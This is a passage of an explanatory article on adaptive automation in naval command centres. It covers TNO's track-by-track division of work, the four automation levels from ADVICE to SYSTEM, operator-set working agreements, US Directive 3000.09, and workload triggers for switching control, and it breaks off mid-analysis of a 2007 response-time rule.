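# Adaptive automation in military command and control: when operators accept machine control and how control is switched

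## Combat command centres and the case for adaptive automation

Adaptive automation divides work between a person and a computer and lets the system itself change which tasks it does, and with how much authority, while the work is under way. Its usual purpose is to keep the person from having too much to do at one moment and too little at another. Researchers have tried it in cockpits and air traffic control. Military command and control is the work of directing people, sensors and weapons towards a goal. The tasks that shift between operator and computer there can include declaring an approaching aircraft hostile and firing on it. Much of the naval research comes from TNO, a Dutch research institute, where a small group designed and tested such a system for warships between 2004 and 2010.

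### The command centre and its tracks

The crew of a modern warship fights from a room inside the ship, which the US Navy calls the combat information center and the Canadian navy calls the operations room. TWZ's *Red Sea attacks are testing combat information centers aboard U.S. Navy warships* describes a dim space full of screens, with 10 to 20 sailors on watch under a tactical action officer. One of them may report an incoming missile and approve the orders to fire while others keep watching the rest of the area. According to Trident Newspaper's *Operations room demystified*, the crew on the starboard side of the Canadian frigate *Ottawa*'s operations room handle underwater warfare, and those on the port side handle everything above the water. An Operations Room Officer sits in the middle and uses reports from three directors and several other posts to make a plan.

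The more junior posts are specialised. FAS's *Division Officer Training*, a US Navy training text, describes one supervisor overseeing separate operators for surface tracking, air tracking and identification. Their duties under the U.S. Navy's *Navy Enlisted Occupational Standard for Operations Specialist* include interpreting radar pictures and tactical situations and making recommendations to senior leadership.

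All of them work through the combat management system, the computer system the command team uses to build its picture of the surroundings and to direct sensors and weapons. Its basic item is the track, the system's record of one detected aircraft, ship or missile, with its position, type and identity. In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, de Greef and Arciszewski, two of the TNO researchers, use "track" to mean everything the system holds about the object, not only the path it has followed.

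They describe six tasks that a command team performs on a track, including correlation, classification, identification, threat assessment and engagement. When the ship's radar detects something in the air, correlation joins that reading to later ones and to readings from other sensors, so that one aircraft produces one track. Classification determines the type of platform, such as a large jet. Identification determines whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile. *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control* (de Greef and Arciszewski, 2007) lists seven labels for this task. A track is "pending" while the system gathers information, "neutral" if it is commercial traffic and "suspect" if it might attack. The other labels are unknown, friendly, assumed friendly and hostile. Threat assessment estimates the danger to the ship or to friendly units, which is a separate judgement because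 a hostile aircraft may pose no direct threat. Engagement covers both the decision to use force and its execution.

The sixth task, monitoring, is continuous because operators identify an aircraft by features that can change, such as its height, speed, manoeuvres, formation and whether it keeps to a recognised air lane. If the jet in the example leaves its lane and descends towards the ship, someone has to reconsider both the "neutral" label and the threat assessment. To manage the workload, the team usually divides the surroundings into sectors, often by distance but sometimes by speed or identity, and each operator is responsible for the tracks in one sector.

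### Fewer people, more information

By 2000 navies wanted to run their command centres with fewer people. *An Advanced Information Management Support System to Improve the Decision Making Process* (Maas and Wynia, 2000), written at TNO, stated that personnel could account for almost 40% of total life-cycle costs. Computers had not yet substantially reduced command-centre staff. Several navies had research programmes to achieve this reduction, but a smaller staff has less capacity for making decisions, and computers would have to make up for the lost capacity.

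The flow of information was growing at the same time. Maas and Wynia interviewed naval officers and watched command teams in training. The main bottleneck was time, because operators spent so much of it collecting information and discarding what was irrelevant that they had too little left to assess the situation and decide. They also had to follow three streams at once: the tactical screen, voices in the headphones, and text messages on paper or in a mailbox. An operator absorbed in one task could miss a threatening event elsewhere. Maas and Wynia thought better filtering would help but could not solve the problem, because even the relevant information can be too much.

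The setting matters as well as the volume. According to Maas and Wynia, a trained team should be able to handle a single missile attack on the open sea almost automatically, but it must work consciously through its rules when several missiles attack in coastal waters among many aircraft and ships. Civilian traffic adds harmless tracks that the crew must still identify, and unknown tracks take more effort than friendly ones, so a crew near a busy coast can have a heavy workload even before any fighting starts.

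The uneven pace of naval work is a problem for the simplest solution, which is to automate more tasks and leave them automated. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe military operations as long inactive periods followed by short, intense ones in which decisions cannot wait. They adapt an old psychological curve so that it shows performance peaking at a moderate workload and falling when the workload is lower or higher.

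Some experimental evidence supports the upper end of that curve. In a simulation by Cummings and Guerlain (2004), operators supervised Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. The study had 13 or 14 results for each combination of missile number and tempo. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, at both slow and fast tempos. Situation awareness means knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Cummings and colleagues expect the breaking point to shift with the task, tempo, degree of automation and operator training, so 16 is not a general limit.

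Too little work is also a problem, because an operator with nothing to do loses attention and, with it, the awareness needed to step in. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft (2009) warn, in *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System*, that information may overwhelm people in intense periods, and that in slack periods they may not build up enough awareness to act when the system requires it.

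With a fixed level of automation, the designer must choose between two problems. Cummings and colleagues warn that with too little automation, routine work under time pressure exhausts the operator's memory and attention. With too much, the operator's skills decay, the operator no longer understands what the machine is doing, and taking over after a failure is slow and difficult. Accidents with automated air defence have made the second problem a particular concern.

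### Help that comes and goes

In 1988 the engineer William Rouse proposed adaptive aiding, in which a machine helps "only at those points in time when human performance needs support" to meet the demands of the operation. The idea grew out of disappointment with earlier aids. In *Specification of Adaptive Aiding Systems*, a report for the US Naval Air Warfare Center, Andes and Rouse (1992) observed that most aids for operators had failed: organisations either never fielded them or found that nobody used them. They blamed rigid design, in which designers typically computerised whatever they could and left the human whatever remained.

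In their scheme, an aid can make a task easier, as when it filters noise out of a display; do part of it, such as highlighting a warning; or do all of it, as an autopilot does. The designer must also decide whether the aid adapts to the task or to the person, who does the adapting, and what measurement or model shows the need for it. The designer also chooses whether the adapting happens before the work, in anticipation of a change, or in response to one, and how person and machine keep each other informed. Explicit messages are clear but take up the operator's time, while a machine that silently infers the operator's intentions will sometimes be wrong, and then both do the same task or neither does.

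Andes and Rouse had no general answers to these questions and doubted that experiments could ever supply them all. They asked designers to specify aids for a fighter mission with 42 events. Each designer was consistent, but the designers differed substantially in their decisions and in the information they used.

De Greef and Arciszewski later restated the idea in terms of control engineering. An aircraft grows lighter as it burns fuel, so an adaptive controller gradually reduces the fuel flow to hold the same speed. In a command centre, the operator's capacity changes, and the system adjusts the operator's share of the work. It takes over some tasks when the operator is close to overload and returns them when the scene becomes quiet. Their aim is to keep the operator within a band of proper workload, where workload means the demands of the work relative to what that person can handle at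 that moment. Training raises capacity over the years and fatigue lowers it over a watch, so the same twenty tracks can be comfortable for one officer and too many for another.

The comparison is useful, but it makes the method look better than it is. An engineer can calculate an aircraft's mass from the fuel it has burned, but nobody can calculate an operator's spare capacity that way, and de Greef and Arciszewski accept that no single measure of workload is likely to be enough. The band also requires more than Rouse's original rule did. People often respond to a rising load with extra effort, so performance can hold steady while workload climbs. A system triggered by falling performance may therefore step in late, and one triggered by workload may interrupt an operator who is managing well.

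A switch is any change, during the work, in who does a task or at what level of automation it is done, and a trigger is the event or measurement that causes it. Automation is adaptable, not adaptive, if only the operator can make the switch. If a dozen unidentified tracks entered one officer's sector, an adaptive system could begin to identify some of them itself, while an adaptable one would wait for the officer to hand them over. De Greef and Arciszewski see waiting as a weakness because an officer who is already overloaded will probably neglect the extra job of asking for help. This is plausible for the worst moments, but it leaves open how well officers would manage if they could hand work over earlier.

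By 2007, several experiments had reported better performance, lower workload or better situation awareness with adaptive automation. Some had used command and control tasks in the laboratory, but de Greef and Arciszewski noted that year that none had tested adaptive automation in operational command and control.

### Levels of automation

A level of automation describes how much of a task the machine does and how much authority it has to act without the operator. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. The scale's ten levels range from the human doing everything to the computer deciding and acting on its own. At levels in between, the computer may offer a set of options, narrow them down or recommend one.

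Two of the middle levels of automation matter most for weapons. Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if the operator approves. Under management by exception, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time, so it can launch a weapon while the operator is busy elsewhere. The Dutch naval design uses four levels, from advice on request to action by the machine alone.

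A single scale gives a whole task one level of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the task into four kinds of function, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A navy might let the machine correlate radar readings without supervision and suggest identities for contacts, but leave every decision to fire to people. This division may still be too coarse for some work, and Miller and Parasuraman (2003) proposed splitting each function into smaller tasks with their own levels.

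Intermediate levels of automation attracted researchers who expected them to keep the operator involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) presents them as a way to improve situation awareness and reduce problems when a person has to take over again. They also have drawbacks. Cummings and colleagues report preliminary results from military personnel who matched missiles to missions on two displays. The display with little automation gave them too much work, while the one with more automation, which narrowed the choices and showed them graphically, left out detail they wanted in order to understand the problem.

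### Acceptance, trust and reliance

Adaptive automation works only if officers let the machine take over tasks. Acceptance is an operator's willingness to let the machine do a task or hold authority over it. It differs from trust, which is the belief that the machine will perform well, and from reliance, which is the act of leaving the task to it. In a standard review of the subject, Lee and See class trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, because circumstances also affect whether operators use the machine. In their example, an operator trusts the automation and intends to use it but has no time to switch it on.

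An officer in a command centre may rely on a system without trusting it. For example, an officer who doubts the system's judgement about fast, low tracks may face three at once. The officer can examine only one properly and leaves the other two to the machine because otherwise nobody would deal with them. An observer who logged only the officer's actions would record reliance and might mistake it for trust. Another officer might have great trust in the system's ability to recognise missiles but not accept machine control of firing, and refuse to let it fire because they believe responsibility for a launch belongs to a person.

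A recent US Army experiment found such a gap between belief and behaviour. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 active-duty military aviators perform four simulated flying subtasks at once. Each subtask had optional automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable. Neither the aviators' general readiness to trust technology nor their stated trust in this automation predicted how much they used it. They were more likely to follow a prompt to switch it on when their workload was higher. With only 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust, and handling flying subtasks in a simulator is quite different from commanding a ship. The more the aviators used the automation, the better they performed, yet they did not report a lower workload, which does not fit easily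 with the theory of the workload band.

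## How officer and system divide the work, track by track

The TNO researchers found it difficult to divide work between officer and computer by task alone, for example by having the computer classify every contact and the officer identify every one. Officers identify tracks one at a time, and some tracks need much more attention than others. An airliner that follows its airway and transmits the expected code takes only a glance, whereas a low, fast contact with no flight plan may take much longer. Assigning identification as a whole task means that either the machine handles the dangerous contact along with the airliner, or the officer has to deal with both.

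The Dutch framework that Arciszewski and colleagues published in 2009 divides the work by object instead. In a command centre the main kind of object is the track, and tasks such as identification are processes attached to it. The smallest piece of work that can pass between officer and system is therefore one task on one track, such as identifying track 17. With 30 tracks and the six tasks of a command team, there are 180 such pieces. A conventional design sets one level of automation for each task, while this framework allows the level to differ from track to track. A switch changes the level for only some of the pieces.

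De Greef and Arciszewski prefer this division because programmers can formalise it easily and naval users can understand it. Their claim about users is believable, since command teams already divide tracks by sector. A machine that handles some of the tracks fits into that arrangement as what the 2009 paper calls a "virtual team member".

### Two records of the same situation

The officer and the machine work on the tracks at the same time. The machine continuously calculates its own answer for every track, including those the officer is working on. The system stores the two sets of results separately, the officer's as the human view and the machine's as the machine view. For track 17, the human view might contain "airliner, neutral" and the machine view "airliner, suspect".

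The software compares the officer's view of each track with the machine's and sends the officer an alert, called a signal, when they differ significantly. According to de Greef and Arciszewski, a signal usually means that new information has arrived and that the officer's picture may be out of date. Suppose an officer labelled an airliner neutral ten minutes ago and has been directing a helicopter since then. The airliner leaves its airway and descends towards the ship. The machine changes its own label to "suspect" but leaves the officer's label unchanged, and the mismatch produces a signal.

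A machine can assign such a label by matching behaviour to known patterns. Arciszewski and de Greef give several examples in *A Smarter Common Operational Picture*. An aircraft that keeps to a civilian airway, transmits a friendly identification code and matches its flight plan is probably a commercial flight. A helicopter that flies to and from an oil rig is probably supplying it. A low, inbound course that will pass close to the ship, combined with fire-control radar emissions, indicates an attack.

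The machine calculates continuously, so it has an answer ready when the officer asks for advice or hands over a track. Storing its results separately from the officer's labels also protects the officer's judgement. In a single record, either the machine's update would silently overwrite the officer's label, or the officer's label would hide the machine's result.

A signal shows that the officer and the machine disagree, but not which one is wrong. De Greef and Arciszewski accept that real operations offer no objective picture to check the two views against. The officer and the machine also depend on the same sensors, so a decoy or a false identification code can mislead both in the same way, and then no signal appears. The machine keeps its view of every track up to date, while the officer updates only the tracks they have time for. If the machine has handled a track for an hour, the officer's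 record of it may be an hour old when the track returns to them.

### Four levels of automation

The two views lead almost directly to four levels of automation, which the Dutch researchers write in capitals.

| Level | What the machine does | What the officer does | Which view counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADVICE | Keeps its assessment ready | Does the task and can look up the assessment with a key press or mouse click | Human view |
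| CONSENT | Also signals any difference between the views | Does the task and decides how to respond to signals | Human view |
| VETO | Does the task and announces its actions | Can intervene | Machine view, unless the officer intervenes |
| SYSTEM | Takes over the task entirely | Works on other things | Machine view |

Authority passes from the officer to the system between CONSENT and VETO. Up to CONSENT, the ship acts on the officer's assessment, however many signals the machine sends. From VETO upwards, the system uses the machine's data to assess, decide and act without waiting for the officer. This is a large change for the officer, although the software only has to read from the other record.

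The names can confuse readers who know the older literature. The Dutch CONSENT level is weaker than management by consent because the machine only signals a difference, and the officer's label stays if he or she overlooks the signal. VETO is close to management by exception.

How much protection VETO gives depends on the task. If the machine wrongly labels a fishing boat as suspect, the officer can correct the label a minute later, probably without harm. A missile launch cannot be corrected afterwards, so the machine must announce it early enough for the officer to understand the announcement and stop the launch. The same level of automation is therefore much riskier for engagement than for identification, which is a good reason to set the level separately for each task.

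### An example with thirty tracks

Suppose one officer on a frigate off a busy coast is responsible for 30 tracks. That is a demanding number by the standards of one of de Greef and Arciszewski's experiments with students, in which the normal scenario had 19 tracks within 38 nautical miles and the overload scenario had 34. The invented figures below show what happens when the system switches identification of the neutral and friendly tracks from CONSENT to VETO.

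| Identity | Number of tracks | Level before the switch | Level after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | CONSENT | VETO |
| Friendly | 5 | CONSENT | VETO |
| Unknown | 5 | CONSENT | CONSENT |
| Suspect | 3 | CONSENT | CONSENT |
| Hostile | 1 | CONSENT | CONSENT |

Before the switch, the officer identifies all 30 tracks and receives a signal whenever the machine view differs from the officer's. Unanswered signals pile up as more contacts appear, and their number is one of the measurements that can trigger a switch. After the switch, all 30 tracks stay on the tactical screen, but the machine's labels are the ones used for 21 of them. Instead of signals to answer about the identity of those 21, the officer gets short announcements, for example that the machine has confirmed an airliner as neutral. At SYSTEM, these announcements would also stop.

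The division changes with the situation. If one of the 16 neutral aircraft leaves its airway and the machine relabels it as suspect, it is no longer in a group the machine may handle. Its identification goes back to the officer, who now has ten tracks to identify instead of nine.

The number of tracks the officer must identify has fallen by 70%, from 30 to 9, but the officer's load falls by less because the remaining tracks are the hard ones. De Greef and Arciszewski expect unknown, suspect and hostile tracks to take the most effort, because the officer keeps returning to an unknown track to learn more about it and has to judge the intentions of a hostile one. If a hard track takes three times the effort of an easy one (a ratio chosen only for illustration), identification took 21 + (9 × 3) = 48 units of effort before the switch and takes 27 afterwards, a reduction of about 44% before subtracting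 the time the officer spends reading announcements. The division of threat assessment and the other tasks is unchanged for all 30 tracks. The officer also spends less effort moving attention from one track to another, because there are fewer tracks to move between.

This rule is circular because it uses a track's identity to decide who should identify it. Someone must therefore have labelled the track already. If the rule relies on the officer's label, the officer has to look at every new contact first. If it relies on the machine's label, the machine's mistakes also affect the division of work, and a hostile aircraft mislabelled as neutral stays with the machine when the officer should be handling it.

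De Greef and Arciszewski compared smuggling scenarios with conventional warfare scenarios in a simulated combat management system, using eight warfare officers and assistants of the Royal Netherlands Navy. The smuggling scenarios had a larger share of ambiguous tracks in both the human view and the machine view. In the machine view the increase came from both unknown and suspect tracks, but in the human view it came only from unknown tracks. People and software evidently used the label "suspect" differently, so a rule that kept suspect tracks with the officer would have selected different tracks depending on whose label it used. The comparison does not show whose labels were better. One cautious solution would be to hand a track to the machine only when both the officer and the machine classify it as neutral or friendly. The officer would have to look at each new contact once, and the machine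 would then do the repeated checks.

The researchers themselves point out another limit of dividing the work by track. In a passage repeated from the 2009 paper, Arciszewski and de Greef note that command teams also deal with more abstract objects, including formations, task groups, mission objectives and tactical patterns. At this level, warfare officers go beyond perceiving the situation to interpreting it and predicting what comes next. Five fishing boats might each look neutral while all converging on the same point ahead of the ship, and an officer who has handed all five over to the system may never see the pattern.

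To remedy this, they propose a picture with five layers. The lowest shows where the units are, and the layers above it show what each unit can do and is doing, what plan it serves, what the commander intends and what the whole operation is for. Existing air and sea pictures cover little more than the lowest layer. The researchers checked their model in discussions with naval personnel and were planning experiments. In principle, the 2009 framework could treat a formation as an object with its own tasks, but a machine would first have to recognise the formation, which is harder than labelling a single aircraft.

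### Working agreements

Nothing described so far would stop the system from taking more and more of the work as the load rose. Arciszewski and colleagues prevent this with working agreements, rules that the user sets in advance and that fix the lowest and highest level of automation allowed for a task. The system may move between these bounds but never outside them. For a group of tracks *c* and a task *t*, the rule is

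lower(*c*, *t*) ≤ L(*i*, *t*) ≤ upper(*c*, *t*) for every track *i* in *c*.

The officer in the example might allow identification of neutral and friendly tracks to range from CONSENT to VETO, hold identification of suspect and hostile tracks at CONSENT, and allow engagement to range only from ADVICE to CONSENT. The system then could not fire on its own authority, however overloaded the officer became. The upper bound is meant to prevent what the 2009 paper calls "unwanted appropriation of responsibility by the machine".

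The lower bound guarantees a minimum of help. With a lower bound of CONSENT on identification, the officer always receives signals about stale labels, even on a quiet watch when the system might otherwise drop back to ADVICE. The two bounds also limit how much the system can adapt. If they are equal, the level for that task never changes. If every upper bound is CONSENT, the machine never takes over a task, and adaptation only switches warnings on and off.

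Arciszewski and colleagues describe their method as easy to comprehend and "likely to be accepted by the end user". They based this expectation on reasoning, since people tend to object less to a limit they have chosen themselves, but had no operational experience to support it. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* reports the group's trial with eight naval officers, which took place before the 2009 paper appeared. The trial does not settle whether users would accept the method, because it compared an adaptive system with a non-adaptive one and did not isolate the effect of working agreements.

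To test this directly, researchers could first let officers write their own agreements and record where they set the upper bounds. If most stopped at CONSENT for every task, they would have accepted the agreements but not the automation. The researchers could then let the machine make some mistakes during several weeks of exercises and see whether the officers lowered the bounds, and whether they later raised them again. To test whether choosing the bounds matters in itself, the designer could give a second group exactly the same bounds. If this group stopped the machine's actions more often than the first, that would support the idea that choice produces acceptance. Questionnaires alone would not be enough, since the US Army aviators in the experiment by Ranes and colleagues did not use automation in proportion to the trust they reported.

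### Command by veto

Navy captains delegated limited authority to other people long before adaptive automation. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article written for the Australian Army's journal, traces the practice to the years from the Second World War to the 1950s. Before radar, a captain on the bridge could see most of what mattered and slept a few metres away. Radar brought in information that nobody on the bridge could use quickly enough, so the US Navy moved the work of handling it to a combat information center. Aircraft and guided weapons then made engagements so fast that no captain could stay available and well informed around the clock. Captains began to let warfare officers make decisions for them, usually about the use of weapons.

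Under command by veto, which the US and other allied navies call command by negation, a trained officer makes decisions within defined limits while the commander is in the room or listening on a communication circuit. The commander speaks only to change or stop a decision, and the officer may take silence as approval. The method mostly covers defensive actions and routine procedures, for which the crew has planned its responses.

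The warfare officer's authority has specific limits. The officer may be free to answer a challenge from a foreign warship with an authorised reply and tell the commander immediately afterwards, which closely resembles the Dutch VETO level. Launching a helicopter may require more consultation, and the officer never has authority to launch a Tomahawk strike. The officer's freedom can also change when the commander leaves the operations room.

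Working agreements resemble a practice naval officers already know, which may help officers accept them. But that practice depends on a shared tactical understanding between the commander and the officer, usually the principal warfare officer, and on the officer taking initiative on the commander's behalf. An officer can inspect the Dutch machine's picture of the tracks, but this is a much weaker basis for delegation than years of common training.

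De Greef and Arciszewski write that at SYSTEM the machine takes over the human's responsibility for certain tasks. Under command by veto, however, the commander delegates only authority and always remains accountable. A navy that adopted the Dutch framework would presumably read "responsibility" narrowly, as doing the task and making the decisions it involves. The captain would still have to answer for what the machine did at SYSTEM, including actions that nobody on board saw at the time.

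### Preset rules in combat systems

On Australia's Hobart-class destroyers, a crew member programs the Aegis combat system in advance to fire a missile, or to recommend firing one, when a threat meets certain parameters. In one arrangement, the system responds as programmed unless a person watching it intervenes. In the other, a person must physically act at certain points before a missile can leave the ship. People make the command decisions in both arrangements, but in the first they make most of them when they program the system.

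Under a preset firing rule, such as those in Aegis, the system fires if a contact meets set parameters, so someone who knows the settings and the track data can work out what it will do. A working agreement sets only a range of automation levels, and the system's exact level within that range also depends on the officer's load at that moment. Someone who knows the agreement can therefore rule out levels outside the range but cannot tell which level the system will use. Adaptive automation is meant to be flexible in this way, but the flexibility makes the machine's behaviour harder to predict, and a captain who has to answer for that behaviour may see this as a disadvantage.

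Working agreements later appeared in IMPACT, a US project on how a few people could control several teams of uncrewed vehicles. Its task manager, a partly working prototype in 2016, was meant to recognise when a job needed doing and assign it to a person, a software assistant or both. Users' working agreements determined how much authority the task manager had over these assignments, so they limited how work was assigned as well as how it was carried out. The operator could also take full control of a process, which ended any agreement about it.

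The IMPACT designers believed that agreements would increase trust because users could predict what the software would do. They also recognised that people who can always override the automation might use it less than its quality deserves. They had not yet run experiments to measure these effects, so the American project adopted the Dutch expectation about acceptance without adding evidence for it.

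### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Governments set limits too. The main American text is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a version from November 2012. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including those on crewed armed platforms, so it applies to warships.

The directive determines when a system with a high degree of autonomy needs an additional formal review before anyone may develop it. It also requires designers to give commanders and operators the means to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It does not prohibit any particular type of weapon, and Lawfare describes the belief that it bans or caps automation as a widespread misperception, even within the Defense Department. The upper bound of a working agreement is a cap that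 the software enforces from moment to moment, whereas the directive works mainly through reviews and design requirements, long before a ship sails.

Its allies use equally general language. According to The Cove, an Australian Army site, the United Kingdom requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases specifies whether the machine may identify neutral aircraft at VETO, or how many seconds an officer must have to veto a missile launch, so someone in the navy still has to set the bounds for each task.

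The American rules are also changing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. The requirements above come from the 2023 text.

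One dispute about the update, over how to define an autonomous weapon, bears on how work is divided in a command centre. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the definition to include software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Just Security prefers to tighten the existing definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition either. Under a broad definition like the one CSIS proposes, a combat management system that identified hostile tracks and chose among them might count as part of a weapon even if an officer fired every missile. A navy would then have to consider the upper bound for identification almost as carefully as the one for engagement.

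### Limits set in calm

Working agreements, veto delegations and preset firing rules share a weakness. People set these limits in advance, when they have time to think, but the limits may later apply in situations those people never imagined.

An upper bound can turn out to be too low. Suppose the officer has capped engagement at CONSENT, and four missiles appear while the officer is guiding a helicopter. The machine has assessed all four but cannot engage them without the officer's consent. Command by veto partly addresses this problem, because a warfare officer always has the right and the duty to use force in self-defence, whatever the delegation, and informs the commander afterwards. A designer could copy this exception and let the machine exceed its upper bound in an emergency, but the machine would then determine what counted as an emergency and so gain authority that the agreement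 had denied it.

An upper bound can also turn out too high, and this may be harder to notice. An officer might reasonably give the machine all neutral air traffic after a week in which every airliner kept to its airway. Then a neighbouring state closes its airspace and dozens of flights take unusual routes. The agreement still covers "neutral" tracks, but the behaviour the machine uses to identify them has changed. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 allowed for such surprises. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it listed "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of weapon failure, along with jamming, spoofing and decoys. Such failures can cause an "unintended engagement", in which force harms people or objects that the operators never meant to target.

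An opponent can create the surprise deliberately. Arciszewski and de Greef stress that an adversary plots against the operation and may hide among civilians. If attackers learn that aircraft in an airway receive little human attention, they have a reason to fly there.

Naval practice reduces the problem by using more than one set of limits. Delegations used to widen as a ship moved from cruising watches to defence watches to action stations. On highly automated destroyers, they now depend more closely on the situation, mainly the readiness of the weapons. Working agreements could similarly have a prepared set of bounds for each posture, so that an officer under attack could change the whole set with one command instead of editing dozens of entries. This would help in tense but familiar situations, but much less in ones the planners had not foreseen.

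An override such as the one in IMPACT partly closes the remaining gap by letting an officer take work back from a machine that has too much authority, provided the officer notices the problem and has time to act. It doesn't help an officer who is already overloaded and whose agreement stops the machine from helping. Where a mistake is easy to reverse, as with most identity labels, a navy can set a high upper bound on the machine's authority and rely on the officer to correct errors. For firing, it has to decide in advance whether to risk answering an attack too late or shooting at something harmless.

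The Dutch trial could not show how well agreements hold up in situations officers don't expect, because the researchers developed its four scenarios with experts from the same navy as the participants. In a harder test, officers would set their bounds first, and a separate team would then read those bounds and write scenarios designed to make them fail.

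## Triggers taken from tactical events, operator performance and task load

A working agreement limits how far the machine's authority over a task can change, but a separate trigger must determine when it changes. De Greef and Arciszewski consider deciding when to change it one of the most critical problems in designing an adaptive system.

### Five families of trigger

In 1992 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and others sorted triggers into five categories. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, apply these categories to soldiers who supervise robots, and de Greef and Arciszewski use them for warships.

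| Family | What causes a switch | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical events | A predefined event outside the ship | A hostile missile passes a set distance before anyone has engaged it | Takes no account of how the operator is coping |
| Operator performance | Slower or less accurate work | The officer takes longer to answer signals | Responds only after the work has suffered |
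| Physiology | A change in the operator's body | Heart rate or brain activity changes | Many things besides workload affect the measurements |
| Models of cognition | A calculation of the load that the situation should impose | Many unidentified tracks enter the officer's sector | Tends to treat all operators alike |
| Hybrids | A combination of the other four | Answers slow down while the sector is filling up | The designer must decide what to do when the measures disagree |

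Critical events are the simplest triggers to use. For example, when a military aircraft begins a "pop-up" attack, in which it approaches low and then climbs sharply to release its weapon, the start of the manoeuvre can switch on all its automatic defences. Planners can choose such events before a mission to suit current tactics, but they can include only the events they foresee. Each event also triggers the same automation regardless of how busy the operator is.

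Performance triggers respond to the individual, but there are few good measures of performance on a warship. In laboratories, researchers often give participants a second, artificial task and treat a falling score on it as a sign that the main task is using up their capacity. De Greef and Arciszewski reject this for real command centres, where the measurements have to come from the officer's ordinary work. They also can't count an officer's mistakes, because nobody knows at the time which labels are wrong. Speed is easier to measure, but Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo warn that performance measures can take from tens of seconds to many minutes to register a change, and an aircraft at 480 knots covers eight nautical miles every minute.

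A model of cognition estimates the load from the situation, so the system can act before performance falls. Some models are elaborate and infer the operator's intentions from patterns of activity, but a model can be as simple as a count of aircraft. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a 1997 study by Hilburn and colleagues in which military air traffic controllers used a computer aid for planning descents. Pupil and heart-rate measurements indicated that the controllers' workload was lower when the aid appeared only above a threshold of traffic density than when it ran all the time. Model-based and critical-event triggers overlap here, since a designer could also call the crossing of a traffic threshold a critical event.

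Hybrid triggers combine measures because each one is ambiguous on its own. In *Adaptive automation and cue invocation*, Park, Trafton and colleagues (2013) studied a hybrid that combined critical events with the operator's allocation of attention, inferred from eye movements. The Dutch hybrid avoids bodily measurements and instead combines the officer's performance with a model of the load the tracks create. It has a separate mechanism for critical events.

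### Local and global aiding

The separate mechanism exists because an officer can miss a dangerous track without being overloaded. The officer may have been watching something else or have judged the track harmless earlier. De Greef and Arciszewski use the term "local aiding" for help with a single missed track or task. Global aiding is help with a general overload, in which the machine takes over part of the work and returns it when the scene becomes quiet.

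Global and local aiding apply to different tracks. In global aiding, the machine should take over the work that the officer can give up with the least harm to situation awareness. In the example with thirty tracks, that meant identifying neutral and friendly traffic. Local aiding concerns a track that needs attention now, so the machine may have to act on one of the most important tracks on the screen.

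Local aiding starts when little time remains for a necessary action. In naval work, designers can usually express that time as a distance from the ship, or from another unit that needs protection. One such boundary is the identification safety range, the distance by which someone must have identified an approaching track. A track that crosses it unidentified triggers the aiding. Other boundaries come from the ship's weapons. The most important is a weapon's minimum range, because the crew cannot use the weapon on a target closer than that.

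Distance is an imperfect substitute for the time a contact needs to reach the ship. If a navy set the identification safety range at 25 nautical miles, an aircraft crossing it at 480 knots could be over the ship in about three minutes, while a fishing boat at 10 knots would need two and a half hours. With a single range, the automation would either help very late with aircraft or often help needlessly with boats, so the designer would need to set separate ranges for different speeds or calculate the time directly.

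A trigger of this kind also cannot distinguish an officer who has missed the track from one who is deliberately waiting. De Greef and Arciszewski include both cases in local aiding, and mention officers who postpone a decision with far-reaching consequences. Postponement can be the right choice, for example when an officer has sent a helicopter to look at an unknown ship and is waiting for its report. A machine that assigned an identity at the boundary would then replace good judgement with a guess based on less information. The working agreement limits this harm if it caps identification at CONSENT, because crossing the boundary can then only produce a warning, which the waiting officer can ignore.

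If global aiding worked perfectly, the officer would always have enough attention to spare and local aiding would be unnecessary. De Greef and Arciszewski do not expect this in practice, because people become distracted or fixate on one problem. They regard local aiding as a safety net that should rarely be needed, so frequent local aiding would suggest that the global trigger was badly set.

### The response-time rule of 2007

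The first global trigger the pair examined in detail was the time an officer takes to acknowledge a signal. The system learns how quickly a particular officer normally answers. If the answers later become slower than normal, it infers overload and takes on more authority.

In 2007, de Greef and Arciszewski defined "slower than normal" as slower than the officer's mean response time plus one standard error. They applied the rule to recordings from an earlier workstation test in which eight Dutch warfare officers had worked without adaptive help. For the one officer whose figures they give, the mean over three scenarios was 32.9 seconds and the standard error 3 seconds, so help would have started at 35.9 seconds. Of the 21 signals in the second scenario, the officer answered seven more slowly than the band of 32.9 ± 3 seconds, twelve more quickly, and only two within the band, which was supposed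 to represent normal performance.

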